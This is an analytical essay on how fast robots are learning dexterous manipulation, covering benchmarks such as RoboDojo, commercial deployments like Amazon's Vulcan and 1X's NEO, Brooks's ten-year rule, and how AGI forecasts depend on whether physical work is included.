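S1 attempts much longer tasks than GEN-1.5, including potting a plant and making pancakes, which can take ten minutes and dozens of steps. NVIDIA, Skild's partner, reports that S1 succeeded at about 66% of steps in new tasks, compared with 9% for a similar system. In one test, the robot was potting a plant 11 minutes after someone recorded a video demonstration. Skild estimates that one such video is worth about 380 examples collected by hand, which would take 50 to 100 hours to collect.

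A 66% success rate per step can mean a low rate for the whole task. If each step had to work the first time and failures were independent, a ten-step task would succeed less than 2% of the time. S1 can recover from some errors, so its whole-task rate is probably higher, but we can't calculate it from the per-step figure. In *Skild AI launches S1*, van Weelie (2026) gives the 66% as the success rate on new tasks, which sounds much better than a per-step rate. Van Weelie also identifies the comparison system as an equivalent model that received instructions in words, so some of that model's failures may reflect the difficulty of describing ten minutes of gardening in a sentence.

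A third company, Manifold AI, has since reported the same kind of learning. According to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026), its model succeeded at 66% of unfamiliar tasks after one human demonstration, while a standard robot model succeeded at 28%. On familiar tasks, the success rates were 88% and 62%.

Robots can probably learn some tasks from one example, since three companies reported this and are unlikely to all be mistaken. How well robots do it is much less certain, because each company chose its own tasks and comparison. Skild launched S1 without a paper or any way for outsiders to run it, so nobody else could repeat the test.

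### Shared tests

Shared benchmarks reduce this problem by giving every model the same tasks. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 42 tasks in simulation and 18 on three types of real two-armed robot. In the real trials, three people scored each attempt without knowing which model controlled the robot. The table shows the best scores as of 3 July 2026. The first five rows are from simulation, and different models led different rows.

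| Kind of task | Best model | Skilled human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, half with changed surroundings | 9% | 88% |
| Precise movements | 12% | 64% |
| Long sequences | 15% | 74% |
| Remembering what is no longer visible | 12% | 74% |
| New instructions that reuse known skills | 2% | 80% |
| All tasks on real robots | 13% | 100% |

The human operators completed every real task in every trial with the same arms. On these 18 tasks, at least, the models controlling the robots limited performance, rather than the robots' hands.

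The fifth row covers roughly the ability that Ai and colleagues reported as a strength of π0.7, but the best model succeeded less than 2% of the time. Several differences help explain the gap. RoboDojo supplied about an hour of recordings for each real task and about 35 minutes for each simulated one, whereas Physical Intelligence used up to nine hours for most of Holson's tasks. RoboDojo's tasks are also meant to be difficult. The July table leaves out π0.7, GEN-1.5 and S1, though it includes π0.5, the best model on the real robots. A developer has to release the trained model and its code to publish a verified score, which excludes companies that want to keep theirs private.

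RoboDojo also measured the problem Holson had warned about. On the tasks in the first row, the model that did best in ordinary surroundings scored 22 out of 100, with credit for partial progress. Its score fell to 1.6 when the organisers changed the lighting, background, objects and clutter. The most robust model fell from 21 to 7. This was a severe test because the models had seen few training examples with varied surroundings, but people's homes vary at least as much.

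The best average success rate in simulation then rose fast, from 8.8% in July to 32.3% by 9 October. VPP2, a model that used only the standard training data, achieved the October score (高, 2026, *星动纪元VPP2获RoboDojo榜首*). On 1 December 环球网 reported 36.05% for the Manifold AI model.

The best score on an unchanged test quadrupled in five months, which we would not expect if current methods were stuck. But most of the rise came early, with the record gaining about 23 points in the first fourteen weeks and about 4 in the next seven or eight. Scores on new benchmarks often rise quickly at first as developers learn what earns points, although RoboDojo checks official entries on hidden layouts to discourage this.

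Success rates also varied widely between categories. Manifold AI's model succeeded at 62% of the memory tasks, not far below the human operators. If the 36% is the average of the five categories, as in the July results, it averaged only about 30% on the other four.

Progress in simulation may not carry over to real robots. NVIDIA reports that its simulated benchmark, RoboLab, ranks models in much the same order as RoboArena, which uses real robots. In RoboDojo's July results, however, InternVLA-A1 came eighth in simulation and second on real robots among the ten models tested both ways. The two sets of tasks were different, and with only ten real attempts per task, luck could have affected the results considerably. Still, a model that scores 36% in simulation could do much better or worse with real objects.

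### Language models at the controls

General-purpose language models have recently begun to compete seriously with models built for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several robot benchmarks into one index. In late November, language models held the top two places on the index, ahead of every model built for robots. The paper attributes much of the recent acceleration to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

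Playground reports that relative capability, measured as the odds of beating Physical Intelligence's 2024 model π0, rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous twelve. The leading model's odds reached 104 to 1, so it would win about 99 of 100 comparisons with π0. A model with one-ninth those odds would win about 92. The improvement is real but smaller than "ninefold" suggests, and π0 itself succeeded at less than 2% of RoboDojo's simulated tasks.

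A second measure from Playground is easier to interpret. It is the share of tasks, across five benchmarks tracked since January 2025, that the best model completed at least 80% of the time. This share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% by November. Results on precision tasks, where Playground had found no measurable progress over that year, also improved sharply. Even so, Playground describes robots as slow and most real-robot tasks as unsolved.

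A language model can control a robot without having learned movements from millions of recordings. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. This approach relies on reasoning about what went wrong, so it is closer to programming a robot than to guiding one by hand.

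VPP2 and Manifold AI's model both beat OpenAI's entry on the main RoboDojo list. RoboDojo has a separate list for systems that use AI agents. In October, 雷峰网's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆* reported that Manifold AI had scored 46.58 on that list and GPT-6 Astra 28.97. GPT-6.2 Astra came out a month later.

These results weaken the idea that manipulation and question answering are separate problems. If better language models also make better robot controllers, then part of what robots lacked was a general ability to understand a scene, plan and notice mistakes. Progress in language models can then speed up progress in manipulation, and forecasts based only on the past pace of robotics will underestimate it. Robots would still need speed and fine control, which reasoning can't fully supply.

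### The comparison with GPT-3

Generalist AI compares its results with GPT-3, the 2020 language model that could pick up a new task from examples in its prompt. Generalist says GPT-3 averaged about 45% on a broad set of language tasks after one example and about 65% after around a hundred. GEN-1.5's higher scores of 59% and 83% are not comparable with these, because GPT-3 reached 65% without further training, while GEN-1.5 needed it to reach 83%. Generalist also tested GEN-1.5 on ten tasks that it chose itself and calls simple and short.

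In both robot manipulation and open-ended question answering, a model trained to predict what comes next became able to learn from examples without special training for it, and kept improving as its developers added data. The first results in both fields were too unreliable for most uses. Toyota's steady gains from more pretraining also fit this pattern.

Robots are likely to improve more slowly than language models did, partly because robot data is scarce and partly because robots are harder to test. Outsiders could try GPT-3 within weeks of its publication, and they quickly found out what it could and couldn't do. Testing a robot model requires a robot, a room and someone to put the objects back after every attempt.

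ChatGPT appeared two and a half years after GPT-3. If robotics took the same time from August 2026, a robot that ordinary people find useful would appear in early 2029. Holson prefers the comparison with Waymo, which had cars driving on public roads in 2009 but didn't sell him a ride until 2024. The same fifteen years from August 2026 would end in 2041. His own minimum for home robots, six years, falls between these two intervals.

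Whether GPT-3 or Waymo is the better comparison depends on how quickly robots become reliable in places they have not seen. An 83% success rate means 17 failures in every hundred attempts, and reducing that to one would require halving the failure rate about four times. Language models became more reliable on many subjects at once, whereas self-driving companies spent years on rare situations, often one city at a time. RoboDojo's changed-surroundings test could help show which path robots are following. The GPT-3 comparison will look sound if the performance gap between ordinary and changed scenes closes as the same models improve at everything else, but Waymo is the better guide if developers have to make new recordings for each kind of room to close it.

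## Robots at work

Companies have started to earn money from robots that use learned models to handle objects. Most of these robots work in places that engineers can arrange to suit them, and people are usually ready to take over when something goes wrong.

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded robots on 14 tasks for Epoch AI in February. They chose tasks that matter economically, use skills that other jobs also need, and have enough demonstrations to judge. For each task, they assessed the best robot of any shape on reliability, speed, cost, and transfer (success with objects and places it had not trained on). They left out scripted and remotely operated robots, which excludes most industrial robots in use.

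| Grade | Meaning | Handling objects | Moving around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task shown | Assemble IKEA furniture; cook simple meals | – |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Separate skills shown, under severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects such as keys; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the rubbish | – |
| Validated in the laboratory | Most of the required skills shown, with reasonable reliability | Sort packages on a conveyor belt; fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom | – |
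| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | – | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Proven commercial value | Pick and place varied goods in a warehouse | Navigate underwater |

Ten of the eleven manipulation tasks were still in the laboratory, while all three navigation tasks were in real use. Rivière and Denain say this is because small errors matter less in navigation. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

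Robots were still far from doing the tasks in the first row. In the best furniture demonstration, a robot held one type of plank in place while a person drove all the screws. Robots could grill meat, but only after people had peeled and cut the ingredients, and none had learned a new recipe from a few examples.

The grades depend on how broadly Rivière and Denain defined each task. Laundry counts as a laboratory task even though robots already fold towels for paying customers, because the definition also covers shirts, trousers and sheets.

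### Amazon's arms

Amazon has more than a million robots, but only a few thousand are arms that pick up goods or parcels, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with an Amazon vice-president. Most of the others carry things. Brooks described the same division of labour in 2018.

Rivière and Denain's main example of a robot in production is Vulcan, an Amazon system with one version that puts goods on shelves and another that takes them off. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. A person checks each item and places it on a conveyor. Cameras photograph a set of fabric bins. Software then estimates how much space the robot could make in each bin and chooses an item that would fit from up to 32 waiting. A hook pulls aside the elastic bands across the bin, a metal plank pushes the contents over, and small conveyor belts inside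 the gripper feed the item in. Force sensors let the robot press against the other goods. According to Amazon Science's *How Amazon's Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions*, the robot backs off before it presses too hard.

People checked the results of 100,000 attempts. The robot succeeded in 85.9%, failed harmlessly and kept hold of the item in 9.3%, and caused a defect in 4.8%, usually by dropping something on the floor. In March 2025 it stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people working on the same floor.

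The version that takes goods off shelves had similar trouble. Between January and March 2025 it received 6,561 requests that software had already screened as suitable for a robot. It attempted 5,157 and succeeded in 4,690, which is 90.9% of attempts but only 71.5% of requests. Amazon's system passed 19.4% of the requests to people because the robot could not deal with the elastic bands or find a safe way to grip the item.

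These figures don't fit well with the account by Rivière and Denain, who put the reliability of such warehouse robots above 99%, based on interviews with roboticists, and write that Vulcan rarely calls for a person. Vulcan may have improved in the year between Amazon's measurements and their report, but they give no newer count.

Vulcan is useful despite its failures because the warehouse has ways to handle them. An item that stays in the gripper goes back in the queue, and a person takes over any shelf the robot can't manage. Defects such as dropped items are the main obstacle to expansion. Amazon's staff stow more than 14 billion items a year by hand, and at its rate of 3.8%, Vulcan would drop over 500 million of them. Hudson and colleagues expect further growth to require a disproportionate effort on defects.

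In May 2025, Fortune reported that Amazon planned to roll out Vulcan further in the United States and Germany in 2026 (Hogg, 2025). By October 2026, the company expected to expand Vulcan's use in 2027, though it also expected to more than double its total number of robot arms in 2026. In *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*, Greenawalt (2025) announced another Amazon robot, the multi-armed Blue Jay, in October 2025. Amazon no longer uses it in operations, according to an update to the page four months later.

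Vulcan also provides little evidence about whether large networks trained on large datasets can produce dexterity, because engineers wrote its movements by hand. It uses learning mainly to interpret camera images and predict which attempts will succeed.

### Towels, laundry and parcels

Robots that learn their movements are also at work, in smaller numbers. Machines from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels met the quality standard. A laundry can easily refold the other 2,000 or so, which is about twenty a day. In a separate test, a DYNA robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, with a 99.4% success rate. Rivière and Denain put its speed at roughly 60% of a person's, but 850 napkins in a day is only about one every hundred seconds.

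Towels and napkins are flat and much alike. Two companies that use Physical Intelligence's models describe their more varied work in an article from Physical Intelligence (2026). Weave's robots fold customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and remote staff step in when a fold goes wrong. Adding Weave's own recordings to the model's pretraining halved the number of interventions per load. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses, and one worked a full shift at "96.4% autonomy".

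If Ultra measures autonomy by time, as Weave does, a person controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One remote worker could then look after perhaps ten or fifteen such robots, allowing for times when several need help at once. A robot that fails too often to work alone can therefore still be worth buying. However, the companies wrote these accounts themselves, for a supplier's website, and we can't infer average performance from one good shift.

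By late summer 2026, a substantial share of the work customers gave humanoid robots was folding clothes, packing boxes, turning packages and moving fairly rigid objects, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). These jobs vary too much for ordinary factory automation, but current models can handle the variation.

### Robots for sale to households

The best-known home robot is NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X. In July, Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reported that 1X would deliver it to American homes at the end of 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month, and that people would control it remotely at first. In late October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described NEO as already on sale but controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. 1X has told the Wall Street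 Journal that families with young children can't join its first home tests.

Remote control raises privacy concerns and also limits the business. At an illustrative wage of $15 an hour, $499 a month pays for 33 hours of an operator's time, or about an hour a day, and leaves nothing to cover the robot. 1X can sell NEO profitably to many households only if the robot soon does most of the work itself.

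Competitors are further behind. Tuesday Labs is taking deposits on Voxel, another home robot with a projected price of $20,000, but *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that deliveries will not start before 2028 and that the hardware still needs a major redesign. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses, thinks robots are 20 to 30 years away from doing home chores, according to *'I do want a robot to lift my dad'* (Shao, 2026).

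### What ten steps do to a success rate

Even with a success rate per step far above the 66% of Skild's S1, a robot's chance of finishing a job falls quickly as the number of steps grows. The table again assumes that failures are independent, and its last column assumes that a household asks for ten such jobs a day.

| Success per step | Success on a ten-step job | Failed jobs per week |
|---|---|---|
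| 95% | 60% | 28 |
| 99% | 90% | 7 |
| 99.9% | 99% | Fewer than 1 |

A robot at 95% would impress people in a video and exasperate anyone who lived with it.

*From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) reports on a supermarket robot that attempted 70 shelf-stocking tasks of about ten objects each. The robot placed over 98% of the objects correctly but completed only 87% of the tasks. If each object had an independent 98% chance of being placed correctly, the robot would have completed 82% of the tasks. It did a little better partly because some tasks had several failures.

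Retrying failed steps can make a robot much more reliable. If it notices each failure and gets one more try, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and it completes a ten-step job 98% of the time. But it can retry only if the failure did no harm. Even if Vulcan repeated every harmless failure until it succeeded or caused a defect, it would still stow only about 95% of items properly, because it can't retry after a defect such as dropping an item on the floor.

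The consequences of a failure therefore matter as much as the failure rate. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) points out that a failed pick causes little trouble if the item stays undamaged in its container, but a person may have to fetch a dropped item, and picking up two items together causes errors later in the process. At this scale, small improvements also prevent many failures. Amazon once compared two ways of choosing which parcel its Robin arm should pick up, using about 1.16 million picks for each. The success rates were 92.3% and 93.7%, and the better method had about 16,600 fewer failures.

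Trials often remove the consequences of failure. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), a robot foundation model had a minute to pack each bag from a pile of 30 into a box. Common failures included grasping several bags at once and leaving a bag partly outside its box. After each attempt, the testers took away the bag, whether or not the robot had packed it, while on a working production line someone would have to sort out the half-packed box.

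Proving high reliability is slow, too. To be 95% confident that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a tester needs about 3,000 successes in a row. If each attempt takes five minutes, testing one task in one setting takes about 250 hours.

### Speed, new objects, heat and falls

Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people at the tasks Rivière and Denain examined. They argue that long hours make up for this, but a robot that works 20 hours a day matches one person's eight-hour shift only if it is at most 2.5 times slower. Slowness matters much less at home, where the owner can do other things while the robot folds the washing.

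They consider transfer the main bottleneck. In May 2026 a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes off shelves in a pharmacy warehouse, at about 40 seconds per box. Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. The company had to train the robot for five minutes on each new product. That is practical in a warehouse, but people would soon tire of doing it for every new item in their homes. The one-demonstration learning that Generalist and Skild reported in August would ease this problem if it works outside their tests.

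Other faults have nothing to do with intelligence. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, could once carry a small box for only about five minutes before it overheated and had to stop for up to an hour. It can now work for five to fifteen minutes and then pause for ten. Some of Agility's robots developed a fault that no short trial would have found. After long service they began to fall over, because a circuit board in the leg had slowly bent and crouching pulled out a cable.

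Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* reports that a humanoid falls down if it loses power, and that Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized humanoid when it is walking. Agility keeps its working humanoids in enclosures away from staff. 1X has instead made NEO light and soft so that it does less damage if it falls.

### Sprinting and picking beans

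More than 2,000 robots competed in 50 events at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. The fastest ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, according to Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, while Understanding AI reports 8.86. Both times beat Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. The best robot of 2025 took more than 20 seconds. Another robot at the 2026 games ran 400 metres in 39.7 seconds, over three seconds faster than the men's world record.

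Half the events, including sorting books, laying bricks, tending a garden and picking up beans with tweezers, had no Olympic equivalent. Roberts thinks these events better test whether humanoids are becoming useful. A running track is flat and stays still, but a parcel can shift, a cable can lie at the wrong angle, and a plate can slip. The robot then has to notice the problem and work out what to do next, which Roberts considers the hardest part.

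Figure's humanoid has already loaded a dishwasher, added detergent and started it, so Roberts goes too far in calling such chores science fiction. But the robot handled only larger items, and the company did not show it in an unfamiliar kitchen. The sprint records show that motors and balance can improve very fast once engineers have a clear target and no unfamiliar objects to handle.

### Brooks's ten-year rule

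Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a technology go from laboratory demonstration to deployed robot in less than ten years. He thinks engineers need that time to learn how a method fails and to make failure unlikely in a robot that works by itself. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he adds that new ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid demonstration, and that a finished product takes many more years to spread widely, especially if it involves hardware.

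Three recent cases give different answers.

| Technology | Early demonstration | Commercial use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking varied goods off shelves | 2015 | 2024 (Vulcan) | 9 years |
| Folding towels | 2010 | About 2025 (DYNA) | 15 years |
| Robot foundation models from Physical Intelligence | 2024 | By February 2026 (Weave and Ultra) | Under 2 years |

The first case starts with a contest Amazon held for robotics teams. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) describes their machines, many of which combined suction with a gripper. The contests of 2015 to 2017 used tens of different items, while Vulcan has to handle millions. The towel case starts at the University of California, Berkeley, where Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and colleagues had a robot fold 50 towels in a row, taking about 25 minutes each.

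The rule works well for tasks but badly for methods. Weave and Ultra could adopt a new model quickly because it was software for robots they already had, and they have since replaced it with better versions. Building arms, grippers and connections to a customer's equipment used to take up much of the ten years, and a new method no longer requires all of that work first.

Brooks can fairly reply that his rule concerns robots working by themselves, and both companies rely on remote staff. By that standard, foundation models haven't yet broken it. If the rule still holds, it would be about 2036 before robots could do without help the household tasks that Physical Intelligence demonstrated in December 2025. That is close to Brooks's September 2025 forecast that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Six months earlier, NVIDIA's head, Jensen Huang,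 had said that useful humanoids were a few years away.

### How much of the gap is AI

Motors that overheat may keep a robot out of homes, but they are no evidence against current AI methods.

Teleoperation provides a rough test of whether AI or hardware is limiting a robot. If a person can do a job by remote control, the robot needs better AI, not better hardware, to do it alone. Human operators got a perfect score on RoboDojo's real robots, which suggests that AI was the limit there, and NEO's dependence on operators suggests the same. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) reaches this conclusion about NEO too, since its newest hands have touch sensors and force control but still lack reliable autonomy.

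The test shows what a robot's body can do for a few minutes under a human operator, but not whether it will last five years. In a 2025 experiment by researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University, a person successfully controlled a humanoid's whole body, but its motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes, and better AI would not have kept it running.

Robots are expensive to deploy partly because of the limits of AI. The robot's price has historically been well under half the cost of putting it to work, and much of the rest is spent setting it up for one site and one task. Robots that transferred their skills better would need less setup. The $20,000 price is less of an obstacle than it looks. Rivière and Denain calculate that a household paying $175 for a weekly professional clean would recover it in about two years if the robot could do the cleaner's job.

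The effect of regulation is harder to judge, because few robots are yet capable enough for regulation to be the main obstacle to using them. So far, companies' own precautions, such as Agility's enclosures, have restricted robots more visibly than regulation has.

For household chores, most of the gap therefore seems to be a limit of AI, which partly supports the argument from slow progress. But Ultra reports that reliability and speed rose with each of Physical Intelligence's last three generations of model, so the remaining gap is poor evidence that current methods can't close it. The share of working time in which a person has to take control would be a good measure of the rate of progress. If Ultra's figure of 3.6% is typical and falls to 0.4% by 2028 on equally varied orders, current methods will be closing the gap. If it stays near 3% despite far more data, Brooks's pessimism will look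 justified.

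## Whether human-level AI needs skilled hands

Human-level AI requires dexterity if its definition includes physical work. If the definition covers only mental work, clumsy robots matter only as a sign of some general weakness in current methods, and that weakness has to be shown with evidence. People who argue from slow progress often switch between these two arguments without saying so.

### How the definition moves the date

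In September 2026, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA declared that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said much the same about GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test.

The researcher surveys include a forecast for AI that can do every task human workers do, including roofing and surgery. Grace and colleagues report a 10% chance of this by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The present state of robots makes the 2027 date almost impossible. Because the forecast covers physical work, evidence from robot manipulation can refute it directly.

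In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to forecast the arrival of AGI, using a definition that covers only mental work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

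The 2050 date is three years later than 2047, even though leaving out physical work should make it earlier. The difference widens after allowing for the 20% chance that the milestone doesn't come this century. The chance of reaching it by 2050 is then only 40%, half of the remaining 80%, and the panel's overall even-odds date is roughly 2057.

The two groups were different people answering different questions, and wording alone can change forecasts more than whether the question includes physical work. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents years and asked for probabilities, and gave others probabilities and asked for years. The 50% date for every task was 34 years away in one version and 17 in the other. Before answering the question about every *occupation*, which produced the much later date of 2116, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers,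 then name a job likely to be among the last automated. That may have brought difficult physical work to mind, though nobody has tested this explanation.

*Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that early 2026 forecasts on the site Metaculus gave dates of February 2028 for "weakly general AI" and July 2033 for "general AI". The harder milestone requires a robot to assemble a detailed model car from instructions. It also requires the system to pass for human through two hours of hostile questioning, so the need for skilled hands accounts for only part of the five-year gap.

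Leaders of Google DeepMind expect AGI much sooner and define it by mental ability. Demis Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities and expects it in two to three years, according to Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) traces the forecast to an interview in the Wall Street Journal's magazine. Hassabis has proposed a severe test in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, which Einstein did without unusual manual skill.

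Shane Legg, who co-founded the company, uses a lower bar. His "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do, without matching the feats of exceptional people. Since 2011, Legg has put the odds of reaching AGI by 2028 at about even, and he has not pushed the date back.

| Milestone | Physical work included? | Forecast | When made |
|---|---|---|---|
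| Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | Yes | 50% by 2047 | October 2023 |
| Every occupation | Yes | 50% by 2116 | October 2023 |
| "General AI" on Metaculus | Yes | July 2033 | Early 2026 |
| "Weakly general AI" on Metaculus | No | February 2028 | Early 2026 |
| Every mainly non-physical occupation | No | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Full range of cognitive abilities (Hassabis) | No | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 |
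| "Minimal AGI" (Legg) | No | About 50% by 2028 | Since 2011 |

The forecasts for mental work alone differ by more than twenty years, so the choice of forecaster matters at least as much as the choice of definition. But the robot evidence bears only on forecasts that define human-level AI to include physical work. If Brooks is right that robot hands will still be pathetic in 2036, machines won't do every task by then, but Legg's forecast of 2028, which covers only mental work, could still be right.

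### Mental work without hands

The strongest evidence that skilled hands matter little is how far AI's mental abilities have advanced without them. In November 2026, AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, and a computer checked the proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) adds that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, which are also mental contributions.

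METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress on software tasks by their length. Its researchers time skilled people on each task, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, and *h* is called the model's 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the task in human time, and has nothing to do with how long the model takes.

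The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, though the two end points alone would give 4.2 months. At the faster rate, the horizon would reach about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, in another 22 months.

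That extrapolation is less certain than the trend behind it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. The 27-hour figure could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

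A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can do also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This affects the early part of the trend more than the recent part, because difficulty rises steadily with length beyond half an hour.

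A bigger problem is that the tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR acknowledges this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and reports that models do worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared task lengths inferred from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their own internal work. He reports that at an 80% success rate, the inferred lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam was criticizing extrapolation from another index, so his comparison doesn't refute METR's own measurements, but it is a good reason not to read 27 hours as three days of an employee's work.

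The forecasters' panel has erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the best 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. An expert surprised by that result might now give an earlier date than 2050.

### Whether AI could solve robotics itself

If AI can do research without hands, it might work out how to give robots better ones. In that case, including physical work in the definition of human-level AI would delay its arrival only by the time this takes, perhaps a few years rather than several decades.

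In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, say they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than its best human ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who previously expected it sooner than anyone else in the group, had given even odds of reaching it before 2029.

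They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check this estimate because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also concerns software research, where an experiment needs only a computer.

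Robotics has steps that faster thinking can't shorten in the same way. Someone has to machine the fingers, wear them out, record people at work and pick up whatever the robot drops. If these steps take a share *p* of a project and AI does everything else *s* times faster, the project takes

*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*

of its original time. Suppose physical work is half of a ten-year project. Doing the rest ten times faster cuts the total to 5.5 years, and doing it a hundred times faster cuts it only to about 5. If physical work is 80% of the project, even unlimited intelligence leaves eight years.

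But *p* can change, because better research can reduce the amount of physical work. Robots that learn a task from one demonstration need fewer recordings, and simulation can replace some of the practice. In 2019 OpenAI trained a neural network to turn a Rubik's cube with a simulated robot hand, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of experience, then ran the network on a real hand. It succeeded on the hardest scrambles only about 20% of the time. OpenAI later closed the robotics team, and the team's leader, Wojciech Zaremba, pointed to the lack of data. Wet cloth is also much harder to simulate than a rigid cube.

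Money can also buy many robots practising at once. Ten thousand robots working 20 hours a day would collect as many hours as Generalist's whole dataset in two and a half days. They would need twelve years to reach the 100,000 years that Goldberg estimated for text and images, so a crash programme would need many more robots or a method that learns from less data. AI might find such a method quickly, but it could not quickly build the factories to make more robots without the robots it was trying to improve.

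There is little direct evidence so far that AI speeds up robotics. The best evidence is the recent jump in robot benchmark scores when general language models were used to control the robots, and those gains came mainly in software. A fair guess is that AI systems doing research would shorten the wait for dexterous robots considerably, but by a smaller factor than the wait for better software.

### Whether intelligence depends on a body

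Some researchers think a system without a body can't fully master mental work. The idea goes back to the start of the field. Brooks points to a 1948 essay in which Alan Turing described the sure way to build an intelligent machine as replacing a man part by part with machinery and letting the result "roam the countryside" to find things out. Turing thought this was impractical and suggested starting with subjects that needed little contact with the world, including chess, cryptography and mathematics. He also listed learning human languages, but feared it depended too much on senses and movement.

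Brooks developed the idea in the 1990 paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, arguing that an intelligent system must connect its knowledge to the world through sensing and action. The same year, Stevan Harnad named the difficulty of making this connection the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines every Chinese word in Chinese could follow definitions forever without finding out what any word refers to.

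An experiment with kittens supports the idea for vision. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein linked pairs of kittens on a small roundabout. One kitten walked, and the other rode in a basket and saw much the same view. The walking kittens developed normal responses, but the passengers failed to put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table. They recovered after about two days of running free. Seeing alone had not taught them how sight relates to movement, but they could learn this later with a little practice. Robot foundation models that start from networks trained on text and pictures learn in a similar order.

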